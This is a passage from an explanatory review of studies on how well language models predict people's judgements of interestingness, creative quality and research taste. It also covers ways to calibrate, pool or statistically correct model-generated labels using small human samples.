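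To measure the whole ranking, Gu and Krenn used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Take one idea at random from the $n_H$ that people rated highly and one from the $n_L$ that they didn't. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks the highly rated one first:

$$AUC = \frac{1}{n_H n_L}\sum_{i \in H}\sum_{j \in L} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

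where $s_i$ is the model's score for idea $i$, the bracket counts 1 when the inequality holds, and a tie counts as half. A random ranking scores 50% whatever the base rate is, which makes AUC safer than percent agreement when most items are dull. But it gives no extra weight to the top of the list, so Gu and Krenn also report how many of each method's top picks people rated highly.

| Method | AUC | Highly rated among its top five | Highly rated as its first choice |
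|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50% | about 24% | about 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.4% | 41.0% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.4% | 45.8% | 45.6% |
| Small network trained on people's ratings | 63.2% | 49.2% | 51.0% |

GPT-4o's top picks were nearly twice as likely as random ones to interest the researcher. Someone who read five top picks would find two or three interesting, compared with one if they read five random ones.

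The small network used 25 features of the concept network, such as how many other concepts each concept was connected to, and never saw the text of the ideas. It learned from 2,247 of the ratings at a time. GPT-4o had a higher AUC, meaning it ranked the whole collection better, but its top five picks were no better than the small network's. The small network was 3.4 percentage points ahead on those picks, which is within the range of chance.

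Under the bell-curve assumptions above, the network's AUC corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27. At that correlation, about 49% of its top five ideas from a test set of 300 would be highly rated, which is almost exactly what happened. GPT-4o's AUC corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36, which implies that about 57% of its top five would be highly rated, but only 46% were. If GPT-4o's top fives also came from groups of about 300, it was better at ordering the rest of the list than at finding the best ideas.

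Differences between researchers may also have raised both methods' scores. Some researchers probably rated more generously than others, and the ranking pooled everyone's ideas, so a method could score well by recognising the kinds of researcher who rate generously. The network could especially benefit, since random splits would usually put the same person's ratings in both its training and test data. Recognising generous raters wouldn't help an assistant choose among ideas for one person. Calculating the AUC separately for each researcher and then averaging would remove the effect.

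A much simpler rule, choosing collaborators whose work is close to the leader's own, might capture part of the result. Leaders tended to prefer such collaborations, with a rank correlation of −0.22 between distance and interest. Ideas built from concept pairs that were likely to attract citations scored slightly lower than ideas from random pairs (2.35 against 2.45), so predicted citations seem to be a poor guide to what interests a particular researcher.

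Gu and Krenn ranked ideas that people had already rated. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether using such a ranking to choose new ideas would raise the ratings. Selection may still be needed even if better models write the ideas. In a small comparison with six leaders, 32.5% of GPT-5.2's ideas were highly rated, compared with 25.0% of GPT-4's and 29.1% of those written by doctoral students in ten minutes each. These differences are too small to show which of the three produced better ideas.

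### Stories and upvotes

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) used behaviour as their standard. They took stories from a section of Reddit where people write fiction in response to prompts, and asked models which of two stories had received more upvotes. To make the comparison fairer, they required the winner to have at least 25% more upvotes despite being posted later. They also removed pairs until the longer story won about half the time, down from 65%.

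Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model without special training, picking the story people preferred in 73% of 2,480 pairs. GPT-4.1 scored 70%, and the smallest models scored below 60%. Fein and colleagues then trained small models on 43,827 older pairs, and the best reached 78%. It was trained to give each story a score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that people prefer one to the other, much as in Elo ratings.

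An upvote records something a reader did, which is an advantage over a survey answer. But readers may also upvote a post because it is funny, well timed or by a well-known writer. The 78% therefore measures how well a model predicts success on one website, which may be what a team running a similar website wants.

Fein and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their best trained model to pick the best and worst of each 64. 46 crowd workers compared the two, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The workers preferred the story the model had picked as best only 56.4% of the time.

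This seems weak evidence that the model works on new stories, though Fein and colleagues present it as confirmation. The test compared the stories the model ranked best and worst out of 64, which is the widest gap its ranking allows, and with only 40 prompts the true figure could be close to 50%. A website that used this model to choose a story would gain little over choosing at random.

One likely reason is that the model had learned from stories written by people, while these stories came from two closely related language models and may have differed from each other in other ways, or hardly at all. On five other collections, most of them largely model-written, the same trained model scored between 47% and 67%. The crowd workers were also stating their preferences, and their tastes may not match those of people who read amateur fiction on Reddit for fun.

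### Good writing against competent writing

A model can look like a better judge of taste than it is if it can reject the worse story for its mistakes. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this advantage in *Beyond Correctness*. They collected 1,800 pairs of model-written texts in English and Chinese, including fiction, poems, speeches and advertisements. They discarded texts with serious errors and matched the rest roughly for length. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality, and a pair counted only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text.

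Fourteen language models, asked to choose the better of two texts, agreed with human annotators 53.9% of the time on average, only slightly more often than guessing would. But Doubao 1.5 Pro, a ByteDance model, reached 68.7% in English, far too high to be luck across 1,200 pairs. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% in Chinese, low enough to suggest that it consistently chose texts with some quality the annotators disliked.

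Ying and colleagues also report 81.8% for reasoning reward models, which are trained to score outputs as people would and reason before they answer. That figure comes from one model, in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two models scored between 50% and 63%. The average over all three models and both languages is about 65%.

This is weak evidence that reasoning explains the difference. Ordinary language models that reasoned did no better than those that didn't. In *LitBench*, training a model to write out its reasoning before answering lowered its accuracy from almost 78% to 72%.

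Ying and colleagues also report that scores vary widely between genres, with one model ranging from 18% to 62%. Some of this variation comes from tiny samples. Most of the percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so there were probably only about 11 pairs of poems, and a model that got two right would score 18%.

Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs in *LitBench* and found that grammar mistakes didn't generally explain why a story lost. Losing stories more often felt dry or confusing, which suggests that the 73% in *LitBench* wasn't mostly due to spotting errors. The two collections also differ in who wrote the texts and who judged them, so comparing them can't show how much of a model's apparent taste comes from spotting errors.

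### Model-written stories and the reader's experience

If a model picks from a mixture of human and machine writing, it may favour the machine's. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) compared five-sentence stories by 60 people and 60 language models. Each writer had to use three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", in an unusual way. Judges rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

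| Judges | Stories by people | Stories by models |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts, five per story | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The model judges had the same preference as the non-experts, but a stronger one. That is a reason for a company with a general audience to use the models, since the readers it wants to please aren't experts.

Ismayilzada and colleagues explain the split by what each group rewarded. Non-experts and models gave higher ratings to stories that used more different words. Experts gave higher ratings to stories whose content differed from that of other stories about the same words, which the other two groups rated lower. But the analysis didn't account for who wrote each story. Models wrote longer stories that resembled one another, so these features may partly reflect who the author was. The experts also identified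 the author correctly 94% of the time, and may have given lower ratings to stories they recognised as a machine's.

Each expert also rated all 431 stories, while each non-expert rated about 14. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the models' stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the stories people wrote. Someone who read all 431 stories would be much more likely to notice this repetition than someone who read 14. If repetition explains part of the gap between experts and non-experts, regular users of a service that picks such stories might slowly come to agree with the experts. A test in which each user sees one story wouldn't detect this change.

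### Maths problems written by models

Mishra and colleagues found a similar difficulty with maths problems. Models had predicted people's average interest in human-written problems well, so the team tested whether models could also choose among model-written ones. Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B and o3 wrote 90 competition-style problems. The team removed the invalid ones and had 30 new participants rate some of the rest.

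People liked the problems moderately well, with average ratings between 59 and 63 out of 100 for all three writers and no clear winner. But models could hardly predict which problems people would like. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a correlation of 0.34 with people's ratings. The published p-value of 0.109 implies about 24 problems, so the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.65. The estimate is also more likely to be too high than too low, because this model was the best of several.

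If 0.34 is right, the selection formula puts the model's top 5% about 0.7 standard deviations above the average, which would help a tutoring program a little. However, a team can't find the best selector by testing models on human-written problems, because the models that agreed most with people on those problems showed no sign of agreeing more with people on model-written ones.

Problems that a model has written to be interesting are probably more alike than those in the human-written set, which makes them harder to rank. Most systems that generate content and then select from it face this harder task.

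### Choosing between research proposals

The best current models have the same trouble with proposals for AI safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked ten researchers in the field to rate them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher who felt strongly confident had rated one at least two points above the other.

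Other researchers would choose the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, and the other 18 models scored within the range expected from guessing. If all 19 models had guessed on 92 pairs, the best would be expected to score about 60%. Still, Fable 5's result is probably not all luck, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned more, and it improved in the same way when it scored proposals one at a time.

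The 77% standard applies to unusually clear cases. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with each other on 53% of pairs of proposals, so they had little shared preference to predict for most pairs.

Baig and colleagues traced some of the models' errors to position bias. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so the reported scores average both orders. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

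Those 18 pairs matter despite being few, because most people who used a model to select proposals would have it choose among several answers to one question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions but 60% overall. If both figures come from the same setup, it was right on only about four of the 18.

### One researcher's taste

Some of the disagreement may come from asking a model for good taste in general when the user has a particular taste. *TIGER* (2026) describes reward models that learn which research ideas a given person prefers. All of them started from the same language model, and differed only in whose choices they learned from:

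| Choices used for training | Match with researcher 1 | Match with researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's own | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other researcher's | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| One of three language models' | 54% to 67% | 46% to 62% |

Both researchers were doctoral students or graduates, and two people are too few to represent scientists. Still, another person's choices were a much better substitute for a researcher's own than a model's were. The language models' choices were also more alike. A reward model trained on Claude Haiku's choices matched Gemini's 91% of the time.

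Models may differ from researchers in a consistent direction. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a research goal and its current results, and compared the next step they chose with the one proposed by the researchers behind the work. When the two differed, the models often favoured scaling the work up or making it more general. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the researchers' choices as correct, and a model's alternative could be a good one. But a person who relied on these models to choose projects would be steered towards larger or more general work.

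A proposed next step is still a stated preference, since the authors might never take it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead uses what researchers went on to do. It gave six language models the literature up to 2025 and compared the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote with papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals covered the communities' topics and general methods, but rarely matched the specific approaches people pursued.

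Expert reviewers who didn't know the source also rated the models' proposals below the real papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for the expected chance of success. Proposals unlike any human paper did worst, which counts against the idea that the models had found good directions that people had missed. This test measured what models write, so it is weaker evidence of how well they would choose from a list.

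### Testing the picks on users

Stated preferences are quick to collect, but a company choosing headlines, adverts or recommendations wants to know what people will click on, finish or come back to. MI-3's *Jellyfish, INSEAD raise dual-audience dilemma as new research shows virtually no overlap* (2026) reported on this problem in advertising. The headline refers to the scores that people and language models give to creative work. "Virtually no overlap" could mean that their scores are unrelated, or only that they choose different favourites from a long list. Different favourites would be unsurprising even from a fairly good model, because at a correlation of 0.5 with people's scores, three quarters of the model's top 5% are outside people's top 5%.

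A field test can avoid this ambiguity by measuring what people do after they receive the picks. For the cooking facts, the assistant would randomly assign each user to get facts picked by GPT-4 or its successor, from human labels, or by chance. All three groups would get the same number of facts at the same points in the recipe, so extra turns couldn't explain a longer conversation. The team would then compare how many users asked for another fact, finished the recipe or came back the following week.

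The group with random facts is essential because the experts found most of the candidates interesting. For the same reason, the differences between groups could be small. If people liked 66% of the facts in one group and 60% in another, a team would need about 1,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is several times as many as the original test could have collected.

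## Improving the labels and correcting results built on them

A team can try to bring a model's labels closer to people's, or keep the labels and correct the results it calculates from them. Better labels help with every use, including picking individual items. Correction works only for rates, averages and comparisons, but works even when the labels are bad.

The right remedy depends on the kind of error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably from item to item, from systematic error, which pushes labels in a consistent direction. The error is random if GPT-4 calls a fact interesting on one run and dull on the next, and systematic if it calls far fewer facts new than people do.

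### Voting over repeated runs

The cheapest remedy is to ask the same model the same question several times and take the majority answer or the average. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a formula for how much this can help when the aim is to estimate a group's average reaction. Suppose $k$ answers share a bias $\mu$, each varies with variance $V$, and the variations of any two have correlation $\gamma$. The expected squared error of their average is

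$$\mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

Averaging more answers shrinks only the last term, the random variation between runs. If a model rates a fact 10 points too low on average, and its ratings have a standard deviation of 6 points between independent runs, its typical error is $\sqrt{100 + 36} = 11.7$ points with one run and 10.1 points with the average of twenty.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) measured the gain on a factual task. Three open models judged whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, three times each. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on the consistent summaries and its accuracy on the inconsistent ones.

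| Model | Agreement with itself (alpha) | One run | Majority of three | Random sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting across repeated runs raised accuracy by one to three percentage points. Turning off random sampling made the answers repeatable but no more accurate. On photographs, GPT-4o would probably gain even less from voting, because its answers rarely changed between runs.

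A team can also reword the prompt between runs and take a vote over the labels. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), GPT-4o mini's consistency score rose from 0.71 with one prompt to nearly 0.9 with a vote over five reworded prompts, and to 0.95 with ten. Voting makes the labels depend less on any one phrasing, but according to the study, a biased model can become more consistent in its mistakes.

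### Pooling different models

Different models may make different mistakes, which can partly cancel out when their labels are combined. On the political texts, Nakamura and colleagues found that a majority vote across models raised agreement with individual human coders by 0.07 (alpha) on average, compared with 0.08 for a majority vote across the human coders. They caution that a vote can also override a defensible minority reading, which for interestingness may be the reaction of a whole group of readers. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), models labeled social media posts about US elections. Voting generally improved agreement with people, particularly when the models came from different families, but satire remained difficult to label.

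Pooling labels helps less when models make the same mistakes. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling, 2025) had 20 combinations of four models and five prompts label 2,459 YouTube replies as rational or not. Most combinations were about 85% accurate against human coding. If their errors had been independent, all 20 would have been right on about 4% of the replies ($0.85^{20}$). Instead, all 20 were right on about 20%, and many were wrong together on roughly another 20%. Some of these shared errors could be the human coders' mistakes, but voting can't correct the ones the models made.

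Pooling did much more for the spread of ratings. Mishra and colleagues tried every combination of two or more of their 12 models on the maths problems, 4,083 in all, and measured the Wasserstein distance from people's ratings of interest:

| Ratings compared with people's | Average distance |
|---|---|
| o3 alone | 21.9 |
| GPT-5 and o3 | 20.6 |
| Mistral 7B alone | 12.4 |
| Mistral 7B, o3 and Qwen 235B | 9.27 |
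| Mistral 7B, Mistral 24B, Mixtral 8x7B and o3 | 9.07 |
| Two random halves of the human raters | 9.5 |

The best pool included o3, although o3's ratings were the furthest from people's when used alone. A model with a narrow range of ratings can still improve a pool if its ratings fall where the other models' don't. Combining GPT-5 and o3 helped little, presumably because their ratings were too similar, and adding a fifth model to the best pool tended to make its ratings match people's less well.

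With 4,083 combinations and only 18 problems, the best pool could have scored best by chance. Mishra and colleagues therefore chose pools on some of the problems and tested them on the others, and the distance was still 9.13. Calling this "human level" is slightly generous, because the human figure compares two panels of about 15 people, while the pool's figure compares 30 model ratings with the full panel of about 30. Chance differences are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the panel size, so two human panels of 30 would be about $9.5/\sqrt{2} = 6.7$ points apart.

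Pooling has a smaller effect when the goal is to predict an average reaction. Amin and colleagues found that mixing model families reduced error modestly but consistently, though the mixture was often still worse than the best single model. A team needs some human ratings to find out which model is best, or which pool matches the spread of people's ratings.

### Calibrating to human ratings

With a few hundred human ratings or more, a team can learn how a model's scores relate to people's and adjust them. Let a model's ratings have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and people's have mean $M$ and standard deviation $S$. The adjusted rating is

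$$x' = M + \frac{S}{s}(x - m)$$

If the model's ratings average 70 with a standard deviation of 5, and people's average 55 with a standard deviation of 20, rescaling the model's ratings to match people's turns a 65 into a 35. The adjusted ratings have the right mean and spread, but stretching them also makes the model's errors four times as large. Multiplying the stretch factor by the correlation between the two sets of ratings gives the most accurate prediction for each item.

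Inoshita and colleagues tested three methods on the emotion labels for Reddit comments, learning the adjustments on four fifths of the 2,000 comments and testing them on the rest:

- Temperature scaling raises each label's share of the model's answers to the power $1/T$ and rescales the shares to add up to 1. A $T$ above 1 makes them more even.
- Bias correction subtracts the model's average overuse of each label. GPT-5.4-mini chose "disapproval" 18 percentage points more often than people did, so the method lowers that label's share on every comment.
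- Isotonic regression fits a curve for each label that converts the model's share into people's. The curve can never go down, so a higher share from the model never becomes a lower one.

The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's labels, where lower is better:

| Model | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
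| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the gap by 12% to 14% for three models but widened it for Qwen3-8B, which had little consistent bias to remove. RoBERTa, trained on human labels, still did much better, at 0.30.

Calibration can fix a cut-off that is too strict, which may have been part of GPT-4's problem with the cooking facts. But it needs scores, because yes-or-no labels don't distinguish a borderline no from a firm one. Calibrating with a single rising curve also keeps the items in the same order, so it won't improve a voice assistant's choice of its best fact.

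### Fine-tuning on human ratings

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled examples, so it can change the order of the items too. In the study of English lessons, small models fine-tuned on learners' ratings scored higher than GPT-4o (0.514 against 0.466). Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, found larger gains on other subjective tasks. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model trained on the majority label:

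| Task | Training texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 5,240 | 48.5% | 84.4% | 75% |
| Positive or negative feeling | 2,075 | 76.9% | 82.6% | 50% |
| Offensiveness | 6,592 | 67.5% | 81.7% | 69% |

The last column shows roughly what a program would score by always giving the more common label. Before training, the model scored lower than this on sarcasm and offensiveness, so part of the gain may come from learning how common each label is.

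Training on majority labels also left the model too confident about texts that divided people. Lu and colleagues therefore used the share of people who chose each label to train models to give a reason and a confidence score. On sarcasm, the average gap between Qwen's confidence in a label and the share of people who chose it fell from 0.22 to 0.16. A more elaborate method gave divided texts more weight when teaching the model to give reasons, then rewarded confidence that matched people's shares. It reduced the gap only slightly further, to 0.15. A team that has several ratings per item should train on all of them instead of on the majority label alone.

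The skill transferred poorly between tasks. With ordinary training, a model that had learned to label offensiveness was 70% accurate on sarcasm, and one that had learned to label sentiment was 51% accurate. Always answering "not sarcastic" would have been 75% accurate. A model trained on cooks' reactions to cooking facts may likewise need new ratings before it can judge another subject.

### When people check the model's suggestions

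Having people review a model's labels may be a cheaper way to get human labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this kind of review with 410 crowd workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They mainly used 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and COVID vaccines. Five people labelled each quote, choosing from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted.

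| | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| Suggested labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| Suggested labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the resulting labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text suggestions) |

The suggestions saved no time. Workers who saw them took extra seconds, possibly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. These workers felt more confident and reported understanding the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as unaided workers.

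GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 because the human labels moved towards its labels, which hadn't changed. Likewise, Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The change in human labels also affected conclusions. Unaided workers found "basing decisions on data" as a motive in 4 quotes, and workers with text suggestions found it in 19.

The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. With 20 labels to consider, an unaided worker could easily overlook one that applied, and a suggestion might remind them of it. Experts might also resist bad suggestions better than crowd workers did. But these arguments are weaker for interestingness, because the label is supposed to record the reader's own reaction. Someone who has just read that a fact is fascinating can no longer report how it would have struck them unprompted. A team can use suggestions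 to speed up other work, but the labels it uses to test or correct a model must come from people who haven't seen the model's answers.

### Correcting an estimate with a small human sample

Suppose a company has 100,000 facts and wants to know what share of them people would find interesting. It can have a model label all of them, but the model's errors go straight into the answer. Prediction-powered inference removes this bias with a small random sample that people also label. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, write the estimate as

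$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first part is the model's average label over $N$ items that only the model has labelled. The second is the average of the human label $Y_i$ minus the model's label $f_i$ over the $n$ items in the sample. If the model labels 40% of the collection interesting, but in the sample people label 80% interesting and the model labels 40%, the estimate is 40% + (80% − 40%) = 80%.

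However bad the model is, the estimate is right on average, but it can be imprecise. With yes-or-no labels, the difference $Y_i - f_i$ is 1 when only the person says yes, −1 when only the model does, and 0 when they agree. If they disagree on a share $d$ of items, and their yes rates are $p$ and $g$, the variance of the difference is $d - (p-g)^2$. When the collection is much larger than the sample, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the sample, and the standard error is

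$$\sqrt{\frac{d - (p-g)^2}{n}}$$

With human labels alone, the standard error would be $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Two cases with 200 human labels and a human yes rate of 80% show how much the standard error depends on the model's labels. In the first, the model labels 40% of the facts "yes", independently of people's answers, so its labels match theirs on $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 44\%$ of the facts. In the second, the model also labels 80% "yes", and its labels match people's on 90%.

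| | 44% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference | $0.56 - 0.4^2 = 0.40$ | $0.10 - 0 = 0.10$ |
| Standard error, human labels alone | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Standard error, corrected model | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Best weight for the model | 0 | 0.69 |
| Standard error with the best weight | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |

At 44% agreement, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the human labels alone, because the model's labels add noise to every difference between the two sets of labels. If people and the model each answer yes 80% of the time, the plain correction improves precision only when they agree on more than 84% of items.

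The last two rows use a refinement from *PPI++* (2023), which multiplies every model label by a weight $\lambda$. A weight of 0 uses human labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. The weight with the smallest variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1 + n/N)\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

The covariance is the share of items where the human and model labels are both yes, minus the share expected if the labels were unrelated. At 44% agreement this is $0.32 - 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0$, so the model's labels get no weight. At 90% agreement, both labels are yes for 75% of the facts, so the covariance is $0.75 - 0.64 = 0.11$. The variance of the model's labels is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, so for a large collection the weight is $0.11/0.16 = 0.69$.

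Chen and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from this. With the best weight, using the model's labels reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about $R^2$, the squared correlation between the model's labels and people's. At 90% agreement, $R^2$ is 0.47, so 200 human labels combined with the model's are about as precise as 380 human labels alone.

If the 75 cooking facts were typical of the full set, the published figures put the correlation between the real GPT-4 labels and people's labels between −0.37 and 0.28, so GPT-4 would have saved at most about 14% of the human labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) point out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that even a negative correlation can save labels, because a model that is reliably wrong still provides information about people's labels.

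How many ratings the model saves depends on its correlation with the individual labels in the sample, which can be much lower than its correlation with an average over many people. In the maths study, the best model's $R^2$ with the panel's average ratings was 0.78. Given how much the raters differed, its $R^2$ with one person's rating would be about 0.23. If one person rated each sampled problem, using the model would save roughly a quarter of the ratings rather than three quarters.

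The team has to estimate the best weight from its sample, and the guarantee of doing no worse than human labels alone holds only for large samples. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), models' preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and the weighted correction helped only marginally. A method that concentrated on comparisons where the model was likely to agree with people did better. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test for small samples, but it needs stronger assumptions about the symmetry of the scores.

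The way the team collects the human sample can also ruin the correction:

- The items must be a random sample of the collection. People's labels on the facts the model liked best say little about its errors on the others.
- The people must not see the model's labels. If they drift towards its suggestions, the measured difference shrinks and the correction is too small.
- The team shouldn't use the same items to write the prompt or choose the model, since the errors on them would then be unusually small.
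- If the team wants to stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough, it needs a method designed for that, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026). Ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee when the results decide when to stop.

Keeping the model's probabilities can make the correction more efficient. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that replacing them with the most likely label can materially affect precision. For example, facts with a 51% and a 99% chance of being interesting would both be labeled "interesting".

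The same approach extends to comparisons and relationships, where a model's errors can produce a false finding. In the study by Stolwijk and colleagues, human coding showed no clear link between whether a video was satire and how rational the replies were. All 20 combinations of model and prompt showed a positive link, and most differed significantly from the human result. Choosing the combination with the best F1 score would not have helped, because those with higher scores tended to be more biased on this question.

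### Groups that react differently

A single corrected average can hide large differences between groups of readers. In 2026, Mehrotra and colleagues extended the method to estimate a separate average for each group, using 200 human labels in total. People first label a random set. A program then uses their age, gender and other characteristics to predict where the model's errors are largest, and the team collects more labels from those groups. To keep the extra sampling from distorting the result, they weight each difference between a person's label and the model's by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a difference with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times.

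These are the average errors, in percentage points, for GPT-5.2's ratings of offensiveness and politeness by age group:

| | Offensiveness: all ages | Offensiveness: 50 and over | Politeness: all ages | Politeness: 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, plain prompt | 20.1 | 27.9 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| Corrected, random sample | 3.9 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 13.6 |
| Corrected, extra labels where errors are large | 6.0 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 11.2 |

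On offensiveness, nearly all the improvement came from the correction itself. Shifting more of the labels to the harder groups improved the estimate for older people by less than half a point and made the average over all ages worse. On politeness, the model alone was about as accurate for older people as the corrected estimate, probably because only 9 to 12 of the 200 labels came from them. That is too few for any method to estimate their average rating very precisely when the ratings vary.

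In simulations, the adaptive method was most useful when a group made up less than 10% of the data and the model's error rate for it was more than 20 percentage points higher. If a company already knows it cares about beginners and experienced cooks, it is simpler to recruit enough of both from the start and apply the ordinary correction within each group.

### Deciding how to use the model

The right use depends on what the team will do with the labels and how well the model does on a blind human sample. A reasonable order of decisions is:

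1. If people can label every item within the budget, don't use the model. The same applies if the aim is to learn why people find something interesting or how much their tastes differ.
2. Otherwise, have people from the intended audience label about 200 random items, with at least three people on 50 or more of them. If their agreement (alpha) stays below 0.2 even with a clearer question or a narrower audience, don't use the model.
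3. If the result is a rate, an average or a comparison, use the model with correction. When $R^2$ is close to zero, report the human labels alone, since the model adds work and almost no precision.
4. If the result is a short list, use the model for a first sift, provided its top choices beat random ones on the sample. People then choose from what remains without seeing the model's scores. They should also rate some of the rejected items, to show how many good ones the sift loses.
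5. If each label has to stand by itself, use the model alone only if it passes the alternative annotator test with a margin fixed in advance, and beats simple baselines such as always giving the commonest label. Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of item changes.

Using a model alone is easier to justify when a project could otherwise get only one or two people to label each item. Amin and colleagues asked models what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, and compared the answers with the judgements of at least 50 members of that group. For women, one answer from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. One person's reaction is a noisy estimate of the group's, while a model can estimate the average directly.

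A team could try the same wording for interest, such as "What percentage of home cooks would find this fact interesting?" The result may not carry over, and Amin and colleagues warn against extending it to aesthetic preferences without new tests. The models' errors grew as the groups became more specific. Longer reasoning sometimes made a model's estimates worse, because the model applied a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say.

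By these steps, GPT-4 should not be used alone to label the cooking facts, and there is little reason to use it with correction. Its value for a first sift is unknown. The RoBERTa model that Vedula and colleagues used instead also needs to be compared with a baseline. If its F1 score of 0.80 is for the "interesting" label, and 81% of the test facts were interesting, calling every fact interesting would have scored higher, at 0.89.
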